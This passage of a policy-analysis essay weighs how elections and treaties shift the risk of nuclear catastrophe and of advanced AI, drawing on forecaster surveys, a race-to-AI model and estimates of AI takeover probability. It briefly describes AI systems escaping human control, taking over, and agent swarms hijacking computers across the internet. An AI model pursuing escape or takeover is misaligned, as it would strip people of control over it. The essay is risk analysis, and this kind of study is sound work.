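The five-year limit is easier to end than the ban. Any five-year period includes at least one US presidential inauguration. If the agreement began in June 2027, it would expire in June 2032, under the president elected in 2028. That president could refuse to extend it without having to claim that an extraordinary event had occurred. But for the same reason, a sceptical government might be more willing to sign the five-year limit.

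Limits that Congress had put into law could still apply to American companies after the United States left either agreement, as long as the law did not make them depend on membership. A president would then need new legislation to lift them, though weak enforcement might have much the same effect. But Helfer points out that Congress can itself put the United States in breach of a treaty by refusing to fund what it requires or by passing a conflicting law. A similar law in China would give the United States less assurance because the Communist Party controls the legislature.

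Drafters could borrow another protection from the Energy Charter Treaty, which continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. An AI agreement could require a departing government to keep its existing chips under inspection for several years. This would reduce the advantage of leaving, but only if the government still allowed inspections after withdrawing from the rest of the agreement.

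### When a government is willing to breach

All these protections depend on a government caring whether it leaves lawfully. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in New START without using the treaty's withdrawal clause, and Iran has kept inspectors away from enriched uranium while remaining in the NPT. A government can also break an agreement in secret, avoiding the notice period and the public explanation while still benefiting from its partners' restraint.

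Stricter exit terms can encourage a government to violate an agreement secretly instead of leaving it. A president who must give two years' notice, and who believes that a rival is about to build a decisive AI system, has a strong reason to start training immediately and say nothing. If the notice period were four months, the same president might give notice. Other governments would then be warned, although four months may be too little time for them to do much about it.

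The terms of an agreement can still affect how soon others discover a breach and how much the cheater gains before they respond. Good verification reveals breaches sooner, which makes cheating less attractive in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Physical limits may help more. Finke mentions proposals in which countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt its use by withholding them. Such a system would restrain even a government that ignored the law, unless its engineers found a way around it.

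Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic safeguard of having countries dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. A government that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, longer than a two-term US presidency. The researchers instead proposed keeping the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they accept that a country might then be able to break out of the agreement quickly.

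## How far a change of government moves the risk of nuclear catastrophe

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers cannot measure how a change of government affects nuclear risk by comparing how often nuclear wars happen under different governments. The evidence consists instead of people's judgements, in the form of general warnings and numerical forecasts.

### Warnings after the 2016 election

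Ten days after Americans first elected Donald Trump, Belfield (2016) argued in *President Trump as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that Trump had probably raised the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Belfield feared that Trump might use a nuclear weapon, stop shrinking the American arsenal, or encourage other countries to build their own. The argument relied heavily on Trump's temperament, because very little stops a US president from ordering a launch. Belfield doubted that Trump would show the restraint that John F. Kennedy showed in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

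Belfield also considered the opposite view, that Trump might get on better with Russia and China than a conventional president would, because he admired Vladimir Putin, had a reputation for making deals and cared little about other countries' human rights. Belfield rejected this, partly because Trump also had a history of breaking deals and partly because concessions tend to encourage expansionist dictatorships.

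Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, expected the probability of a nuclear launch order to be unusually high under Trump because of Trump's erratic behaviour and the difficult international situation. He wrote this in an article quoted in Quartz's *The experts agree*. He also told Quartz that the more a country centralises power, the more its conduct depends on whoever is in charge, for better or worse. That reasoning applies to Russia and China at least as much as to the United States.

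In 2020 Belfield reviewed these predictions and concluded that Trump had raised the risk. Trump had left several arms agreements, and Belfield called him the first president since Nixon not to cut the number of American warheads. One reader objected that Belfield had left out the things that went better than feared. Trump had not used nuclear weapons or started a new war, and none of the allies Belfield worried about had built a bomb. Belfield replied that a rise in risk from 10% to 20% would be very serious even if the catastrophe never happened.

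The reply is correct, but it also means that four years without a catastrophe are weak evidence either way. Suppose someone thinks the risk over a presidential term is equally likely to be 10% or 20%. After a term without a catastrophe, they should still think there is a 47% chance that the risk is 20%. If the choice were between 1% and 2%, they should think there is a 49.7% chance that it is 2%.

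Belfield's narrower predictions are easier to check. He warned in the 2016 essay that if Trump scrapped the Iran deal without replacing it, Iran would probably resume work towards a bomb and the United States might attack. Most of this came true, although it is disputed whether Iran was working on a bomb before the American strikes of 2025. Belfield also wrote that Japan, South Korea or Saudi Arabia might seek nuclear weapons, but none of them has acquired any.

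Other leaders would also score badly on Belfield's three measures. China has expanded its arsenal fastest under Xi Jinping, and Putin made his most alarming nuclear threats while Joe Biden was US president.

### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known measure of catastrophic risk is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, introduced it in 1947, and a board of experts now sets it every year.

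In January 2017, when Trump had been president for six days, the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock forward by 30 seconds, to two and a half minutes to midnight. The magazine explained in the New York Times' *Thanks to Trump, the Doomsday Clock Advances Toward Midnight* (2017) that Trump's statements were a large part of the reason. The Clock has also moved forward under a Democratic president, by ten seconds in 2023, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

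In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board set the Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than ever before. Its statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), blames a "failure of leadership" in Russia, China, the United States and other countries. It says that Trump's early remarks about denuclearisation had raised some hope, but that every major nuclear trend of 2025 was bad. New START's approaching expiry was one of many reasons for the change, along with wars involving nuclear powers, climate change, biological threats and AI.

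The Doomsday Clock can't be used to measure how much a change of government matters, because its setting isn't a probability. No event could show that 85 seconds was too few or too many, and the move from 150 seconds in 2017 to 85 in 2026 doesn't mean that the risk has nearly doubled. The board that sets the Clock also publishes its reasons, which are more useful than the setting because readers can at least dispute them one by one.

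### What experts and superforecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey so far of expert forecasts of nuclear risk. In it, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, spent a median of nine hours on two questionnaires. They answered between March and August 2024, before the US election. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

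| | Median forecast | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Experts' estimates of the risk of nuclear catastrophe vary widely, which limits what anyone can say about the effect of a change of government. If a new leader raised the risk by a tenth, a risk of 1% would rise by 0.1 percentage points, but a risk of 18.5% would rise by almost 2 points.

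There is no good way yet to decide which group's forecasts to trust. Superforecasters have beaten experts in tournaments, but mostly on questions about the next few months. Nobody has a proven record of forecasting rare events twenty years ahead. Williams and colleagues also describe a 2005 survey in which 79 security experts gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, which is mild evidence that experts guess too high, though most events with a 20% chance don't happen.

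The participants then estimated how their forecasts would change if they knew certain events would happen by 2030. A multiplier of 2 means the risk of catastrophe by 2045 would double, and 1 means it would stay the same.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
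| Fighting between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 3.0 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| The United States announces that it will leave NATO | 10% | 1.2 | 5% | 1.2 |
| Arms control agreement between Russia and the United States or NATO | 20% | 0.8 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Arms control agreement between China and the United States | 10% | 0.8 | 7.5% | 1.0 |
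| The United States rejoins the Iran deal or a similar one | 15% | 1.0 | 9% | 1.0 |
| Summit between China and the United States | 70% | 1.0 | 78% | 1.0 |

(Fighting here means more than 500 deaths in one calendar year.)

Wars between nuclear powers change these forecasts far more than agreements do. If the forecasts are right, a new government affects the risk mainly by making such a war more or less likely. Keeping or leaving a treaty matters less, unless the treaty itself makes war less likely. US summits with China or Russia did not change the median forecast in either group. By this standard, the three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 should hardly change estimates of the risk.

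None of the questions was about who would be in power. The closest was about changes in how democratic the nuclear-armed countries are, but the researchers dropped its results because a typing error led participants to answer different versions of it. In their written reasons, some participants expected Trump's re-election to raise tensions with Iran. Others noted that Ali Khamenei, then 85, had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons and that a harder-line successor might replace him.

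The survey may also miss effects that work in several steps, as many effects of an election do. The experts gave Iran a 25% chance of getting the bomb and thought that an Iranian bomb would raise the risk of catastrophe by half. If a restored nuclear deal cut that chance from 25% to 10%, their figures would imply a fall in the overall risk from 5% to 4.5%, a multiplier of 0.9, but their median answer was 1.0. Some experts may have doubted that a deal would stop Iran, but others probably treated a small indirect effect as zero.

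### Policies that could halve the risk

The second questionnaire asked about six policies. The participants expected much more from these than from summits:

| Policy | Whose agreement it needs | Experts' estimate of the cut in risk | Experts' estimate of the chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis line linking all the leaders | All nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| National reviews to find ways a launch could happen by accident or mistake | All nuclear-armed states | 20% | 15% |
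| Joint risk assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, and a halt to high-risk uses | The five permanent members of the Security Council | 20% | 20% |
| Ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty | All nuclear-armed states | 10% | 6.5% |
| Ending the US president's power to order a launch alone | The United States | 10% | 10% |
| A treaty ending production of nuclear material for weapons | The five permanent members, India and Pakistan | 9% | 5% |

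The median expert thought all six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster expected a 42% cut. If the policies' effects were independent, the experts' estimates for each policy would combine to a cut of about 65%, so the experts presumably think some of the policies prevent the same accidents and misunderstandings.

Five of the six policies need several governments to agree. No new government can create the crisis line alone, but one that opposes the line can keep it from including every nuclear power. An election can therefore do more to prevent these policies than to bring them about. The reviews are a partial exception, because each country can inspect its own systems without waiting for the others.

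The policy on launch authority offers an indirect test of Baum's argument. If an impulsive US president were a large part of the danger, requiring someone else to approve a launch should remove much of it. The experts expected the policy to cut the risk by only 10%, and the superforecasters by 3%. About one participant in eleven thought it would raise the risk, because it could slow the American response to an attack or weaken deterrence. But these forecasts cover two decades in which the presidents are mostly unknown, and a rash president could still provoke a war in which another country uses nuclear weapons.

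Twenty-five experts also assessed a successor to New START. Their median estimate was that it would cut the risk by 20% and had a 20% chance of being adopted. Ten experts assessed regular high-level nuclear talks between the United States and China, and expected a cut of 25%. That seems hard to reconcile with the finding on summits, but regular talks might reduce the risk more than occasional meetings of leaders. With so few respondents, the difference could also be due to chance.

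The survey's designers acknowledge that it has a slant. Most of the policies would limit or restrain nuclear forces, and few would strengthen them, although some experts believe that stronger forces deter war better. The survey was available only in English, and few participants came from East Asia or Eastern Europe, so Russian and Chinese experts' views of the danger are largely missing from the results.

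### Forecasts conditional on the 2024 election

The forecasting website Metaculus addressed the effect of an election more directly in *2024 Electoral Consequences* (2024), which invited people to estimate what would follow if Trump or Kamala Harris won. These estimates are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that assume some other event happens.

In Metaculus' *Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, 44 forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 26% if Trump won and 20% if he did not. Metaculus' *10 or More Nuclear-Armed States by 2035?* shows a larger gap. Its 29 forecasters gave a 75% chance that at least ten countries would have nuclear weapons by 2035, up from nine now, if Trump won, and 61% if he did not.

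Both gaps are plausible. A country that doubts American protection has more reason to want its own bomb, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that such doubts have revived discussion of nuclear weapons in South Korea and Japan. China might also expect less resistance over Taiwan from a president who treats arms sales to the island as a bargaining chip. But an unpredictable president might deter an invasion, and a friendlier relationship with Xi might make invading less attractive to him.

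By the middle of 2026, the ordinary Metaculus forecast of ten or more nuclear-armed states had risen to 80%. This does not confirm the original gap, because the world had changed in the meantime, notably through the war with Iran, and some of those changes might have happened under Harris too.

### Why the gap between two forecasts is not an effect

A conditional forecast describes what people would expect on learning that Trump had won, which is different from what his winning would cause. The forecasts therefore don't show that his victory raised the chance of an invasion by six percentage points. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* warns that conditional markets have the same problems as studies that only observe a correlation. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same point with an imaginary version of the 2016 US election.

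In the survey of nuclear experts, participants answering questions about events could take into account anything the event would reveal about the world. A new arms treaty, for instance, might be a sign that relations had already improved. For questions about policies, they had to count only the effects of the policy itself.

The experts' median estimate was a cut in risk of about 20% both for an arms agreement as an event and for a successor to New START as a policy, although one would expect treaties to look more helpful as events. The experts may see a treaty as useful in itself, or they may have found it hard to ignore what it would signal. Different people answered the two questions, which also described somewhat different agreements.

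A made-up example shows how two conditional forecasts can differ when the president has no effect. Suppose there is an even chance that China visibly prepares for war before the election, and that this alarms voters and helps Trump:

| | Chance that Trump wins | Chance of invasion, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| China visibly prepares | 60% | 38% |
| China does not visibly prepare | 40% | 8% |

In this example, the chance that China was preparing to invade is 60% if Trump wins and 40% if Harris wins. The chance of an invasion is 38% if China was preparing and 8% if it was not. The overall chance of an invasion is therefore 0.6 × 38% + 0.4 × 8%, or 26%, if Trump wins, and 0.4 × 38% + 0.6 × 8%, or 20%, if Harris wins. These match the Metaculus figures, even though the president has no effect on whether China invades in the example.

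A common cause this strong is unlikely, because by the autumn of 2024 forecasters already knew most of what would affect the vote, and little of it involved Taiwan. Common causes may well explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If a coin toss had decided the election, common causes could not explain any of the gap, and the gap in accurate forecasts would be the real effect of the result.

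The forecasts also had only 29 or 44 participants, so a few people changing their minds could move the result by several points. Metaculus cancelled the questions about a Harris victory once Trump had won, so nobody can check how accurate those answers were. Researchers can check the forecasts for a Trump victory against events, but a single outcome, whether or not there is an invasion, would give little evidence of whether 26% was a good estimate.

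### Two rough calculations

Even uncertain figures can show roughly how large an effect to expect. The first calculation assumes that a new government changes the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe for as long as it is in office.

The experts' 5% risk by 2045 works out at about 0.24% a year, or almost 1% over a four-year term. If a new government made those years 1.5 times as dangerous as usual, it would add about 0.5 percentage points. The superforecasters' 1% works out at about 0.05% a year, so the same government would add about 0.1 points. The multipliers in this table are invented, and one of them represents a government that makes the world safer:

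| Yearly risk during the term, compared with usual | Change using the experts' 5% | Change using the superforecasters' 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | −0.2 points | −0.04 points |
| 1.5 times | +0.5 points | +0.1 points |
| 3 times | +1.8 points | +0.4 points |

An increase of 0.5 percentage points is too small to detect from events. But a 0.5% chance of at least 10 million deaths means at least 50,000 expected deaths, and few decisions voters make have consequences that large.

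The other calculation covers only one route to catastrophe, an invasion of Taiwan. Suppose an invasion has a 25% chance and would double the overall risk from 5% to 10%. For the average to remain 5%, the risk without an invasion must be about 3.3%, which is about 6.7 percentage points lower than the risk with one. If a change of government makes an invasion 6 points more likely, the overall risk rises by 6% of 6.7 points, or about 0.4 points, from 5% to 5.4%.

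The same method works for the spread of nuclear weapons, if one assumes that the tenth nuclear-armed state would be as dangerous as a nuclear-armed Iran. These results use each group's own estimates from the survey, except that the experts' multiplier for an invasion is rounded down to 2:

| If the whole Metaculus gap were a real effect | Added risk, experts | Added risk, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
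| 6 points more chance that China invades Taiwan | 0.4 points | 0.07 points |
| 14 points more chance of a tenth nuclear-armed state | 0.5 points | 0.04 points |

Adding these figures to those in the previous table would count some of the risk twice, because a government that makes an invasion more likely also makes its years in office more dangerous. These figures also treat the Metaculus gaps as entirely causal, which probably overstates the government's effect, and they leave out any way the same government might reduce the risk.

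Combining medians in this way may also exaggerate the change in risk. The median expert thought a crisis line would cut the risk by a quarter. A quarter of 5% is 1.25 percentage points, but when the researchers calculated the change for each expert separately, the median was 0.85 points.

The first calculation leaves out effects that continue after the government leaves office. A new nuclear-armed state would usually keep its weapons, and a later president could not restore the inspection records that the IAEA has lost in Iran. If a government allowed one more country to build a bomb, most of the resulting harm could therefore come after its term ended.

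If the experts are right, all six policies together would lower the risk by about 2.5 percentage points, five times as much as a government would raise it by making the risk 1.5 times as high for four years. A change of government that allowed even some of these policies to be adopted could outweigh a good deal of other damage, though the experts give each policy at most a one in five chance of adoption.

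### Why a nuclear catastrophe would probably not end humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the 2024 survey, had asked about larger disasters two years earlier. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters worked in teams, exchanged arguments and revised their estimates. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

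| Caused by nuclear weapons before 2100 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies | 4% | 8% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters' figures imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would lead to extinction, and the experts' figures imply about one in 15. Only 13 nuclear experts answered, so another group could easily have given a quite different figure.

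Many forecasters thought that killing even a tenth of humanity would require either a very large attack on cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Killing almost everyone would be much harder, because a war between great powers would probably hit the northern hemisphere more than the southern, and some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic, where nobody would have a reason to attack.

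The main disagreement was over whether nuclear war would cause a catastrophic nuclear winter. Some forecasters believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could, while others doubted that a global war would. Nobody can test the climate models directly. They draw on evidence such as volcanic eruptions, which may be a poor guide to burning cities, and their results depend on how many weapons explode, where and in which season. Some participants also pointed out that many researchers in this field have campaigned for arms control. That is a reason to check their assumptions, though they may have started campaigning because of what they found.

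The tournament also gives reason to distrust the exact figures used earlier. In 2022 its superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. In 2024 a group of superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of more than 10 million deaths by 2045, although a disaster of that size should be more likely than one eighty times larger. The forecasts' end dates differ by five years, the groups were not identical, and the 2022 forecasts were made in the first months of the war in Ukraine. Even so, the gap between the two groups is larger than most effects a change of government is likely to have.

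A change of government appears to have very little effect on the risk of extinction. If a government added 0.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and one catastrophe in 15 led to extinction, the government would add about 0.03 points to the risk of extinction. The superforecasters' figures give about 0.002 points. Both estimates are probably too high, because a war that kills 10 million people is less likely to end humanity than one that kills 800 million.

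The tournament's definition of extinction excludes a collapse that humanity survives but never recovers from. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that nuclear war has about a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. That is close to the superforecasters' figure for extinction alone and well below the experts'. If Ord is right, including permanent collapse does not raise the existential risk from nuclear war much above these forecasts.

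## How far a change of government moves the risk from advanced AI

The evidence on how much a change of government affects the risk of AI permanently escaping human control is mostly argument and simplified models, plus some personal estimates. Nobody has yet built a system capable of this, so forecasters have no record comparable to the eight decades of crises in which nobody used a nuclear weapon.

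### Whether decisive AI arrives before the next president

If companies build AI within a few years that could take power away from people, or give one country lasting power over the rest, the governments now in office would make the most important decisions about it. Voters could not reverse those decisions later, because even a new president who rejoins a treaty can't recall an AI system that has escaped. The next US president takes office on 20 January 2029, and how much they can change the risk depends heavily on how far AI advances before then.

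METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by how many hours a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put this figure at up to 27 hours for the best public models, up from about an hour in March 2025, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, by the inauguration.

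AI also seems to be speeding up the development of better AI. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

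The assessment changed some forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. After such a large miss, the model could easily be wrong about what comes next, in either direction.

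Some developers worry about an even shorter period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) refers to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face and fears that, 6 to 12 months after his September essay, a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet by hijacking its computers. Warnings about AI's power also advertise Amodei's company, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic about its speed. What they expected in six months typically took six to 18. If Amodei's forecast is off by the same proportion, the danger could begin between March 2027 and September 2029, and most of that period falls before the next inauguration.

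The main reason for doubt is that tests may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on what AI does inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's tests overstated the length of tasks AI could complete by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. At METR's doubling rate, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of about 18 months. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

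Errors in the tests seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that is only about four months of progress.

If the timing argument is right, the 2024 election mattered more than it seemed to, and the 2028 election will matter less. Suppose the winner in 2028 could change the risk from AI by 2 percentage points, but there is a 60% chance that decisive AI arrives first. On average, the election would then change the risk by 0.8 points.

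### How rivalry makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

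A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all of them choose the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team expects to gain *x* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *x* to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of *x*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

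*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if the right-hand side is 1 or more. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. The table gives the risk of disaster in other cases, all with *µ* = 1:

| | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everyone knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |
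| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when there are more teams or more enmity between them. It is also more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because teams that know they are close have the most reason to cut corners on safety.

Nobody knows what *µ* or *e* would be for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. A new government could change the enmity, for example by convincing its developers that a Chinese success would be as bad as a disaster. The change would probably be much smaller than the step from 0.5 to 1 in the table, since both Republicans and Democrats are suspicious of China. Many of the leading competitors are American companies racing each other, and their rivalry doesn't depend on who is president.

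There is a little evidence that people behave as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first, but built up a risk. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early habits helped explain unsafe choices, but participants' taste for risk alone did not. However, the risk in the experiment fell only on the person who took it, whereas in a real AI race it would also fall on everyone else.

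Supporters of racing to AGI accept that it is dangerous but think holding back alone would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes their view as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that they overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. If this is right, a government that announces a race partly creates the threat it is responding to.

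### What an agreement changes in the race

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could build trust, merge their projects or agree to take more care than they would choose alone. In a race between two teams with *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team's expected value is 0.25 without an agreement. If both promise complete safety, it rises to 0.5, because each has an even chance of winning with an AI that works.

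Each team could still gain by cheating. Its best choice is to secretly lower its safety to about 0.82, which wins two times in three and raises its expected payoff to 0.54. The honest team's payoff falls to 0.33, still better than in the open race. The risk of disaster is about 12%, compared with 50% if neither team had promised anything, because the cheater cuts only as much safety as it needs to get ahead.

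This partly answers the objection that an agreement without verification slows only the countries that comply. But in the model, cheating only means taking fewer precautions, whereas a country that trains in secret during a pause could build a lasting lead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats verification as necessary even for a mild limit on the size of new training runs.

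An unverified pause also becomes easier to break over time. Gan points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frontier at which development stopped. If the project would take a year at the start of the pause and the available computing power doubles every year, it would take three months if begun after two years and about three weeks if begun after four. A hostile government that took office late in the pause could therefore reach the frontier much faster than one that took office early.

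Gan applies this to a plan in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The agreement would have to survive the US inaugurations of 2033 and 2037. The second would come about two years into the pause, when a breakout would already take less time than at the start of the pause.

A well-enforced agreement would create a different danger by giving a few governments control over a very powerful technology. Later governments would inherit powers such as those in the draft ban on superintelligence, and one might use these powers to stay in office or crush its rivals. A permanent dictatorship could itself be an existential catastrophe, so this risk has to be weighed against any reduction in the risk of losing control of AI.

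A race to build advanced AI could concentrate power, as a global treaty regime could. If one country or company finished far ahead, it might have more power than any treaty body and would need nobody's consent to use it. The treaty regime is the greater threat to freedom if many competitors would otherwise stay roughly level. Supporters of a strict agreement mostly expect one AI system to gain a decisive lead, which is also why they think the agreement is necessary.

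### Company decisions, domestic law and short delays

Diplomacy matters less if developers and national governments can make AI safe without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends heavily on how companies train and test their models and whether they withhold dangerous ones. He wants US law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and to limit how fast AI can improve itself. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

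OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again, as Roytburg reports. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the public should let the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good objection to relying on companies' promises, but not to regulating them by law. A change of government would still matter under such a law, mainly because it could affect how the law is enforced.

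*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that domestic measures are enough. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the United States might gain much of the time it needs without a treaty. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. In that case, the United States probably needs an agreement with Beijing, and much more depends on which governments are in power in both countries.

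Gan warns that domestic limits can also raise global risk, and the race model suggests one way. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a law that cut this team's lead from 0.5 to 0.2 would lower its safety level by the same amount. A law that slows development could avoid this by also requiring safety precautions.

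Even a law that works as planned may gain little time. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, while its other research continued (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

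Waiting periods, during which a developer can't use a new model to help build the next one, do more in this model:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can replace human AI researchers | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

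The estimates are very uncertain, and those in the second row assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A two-month delay would rarely push a decision into the next president's term. The delay's value depends on how researchers use the time, and two months is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured a slower pace, but they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

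### Estimates with and without cooperation

One AI safety researcher has put numbers on what cooperation is worth. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations with progressively less political will to deal with the danger. The chance that AI takes over ranges from 7% with strong international cooperation to 75% with almost no dedicated effort. A table that Charbel Raphael posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, has a probability for each situation:

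| Plan | Chance of being in this situation | Chance of AI takeover if so |
|---|---|---|
| A: strong international cooperation, with ten years for safety work | 5% | 7% |
| B | 10% | 13% |
| C | 25% | 20% |
| D | 45% | 45% |
| E: almost no dedicated effort | 15% | 75% |

Multiplying the two columns and adding the results gives an overall takeover risk of about 38%. If a new government moved 5 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall risk would fall by 1.9 points. Moving 10 points from Plan D to Plan C would lower it by 2.5 points. On these figures, a fairly likely modest improvement can lower the risk as much as an unlikely treaty. Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the leaders and staff of AI companies have a critical role.

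Plan A describes a world whose leaders already take the danger seriously and give researchers a decade to work on it, so the gap between 7% and 75% is not the effect of a treaty. An agreement signed by leaders who don't believe in the danger would probably achieve much less.

Forecasters also disagree widely about the risk itself. In the 2022 tournament that also covered nuclear extinction, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. A government that raised the risk by a tenth would add about 0.04 points to the superforecasters' figure, but 3.8 points to the 38% in the table. These two figures measure somewhat different things, since a takeover need not kill everyone. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did, which is a reason to doubt the lowest figure. But forecasters can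 underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep control of it.

### AI in nuclear command

A change of government can affect the risks from both AI and nuclear weapons when armed forces use AI in nuclear command systems, even if they never let the AI order a launch.

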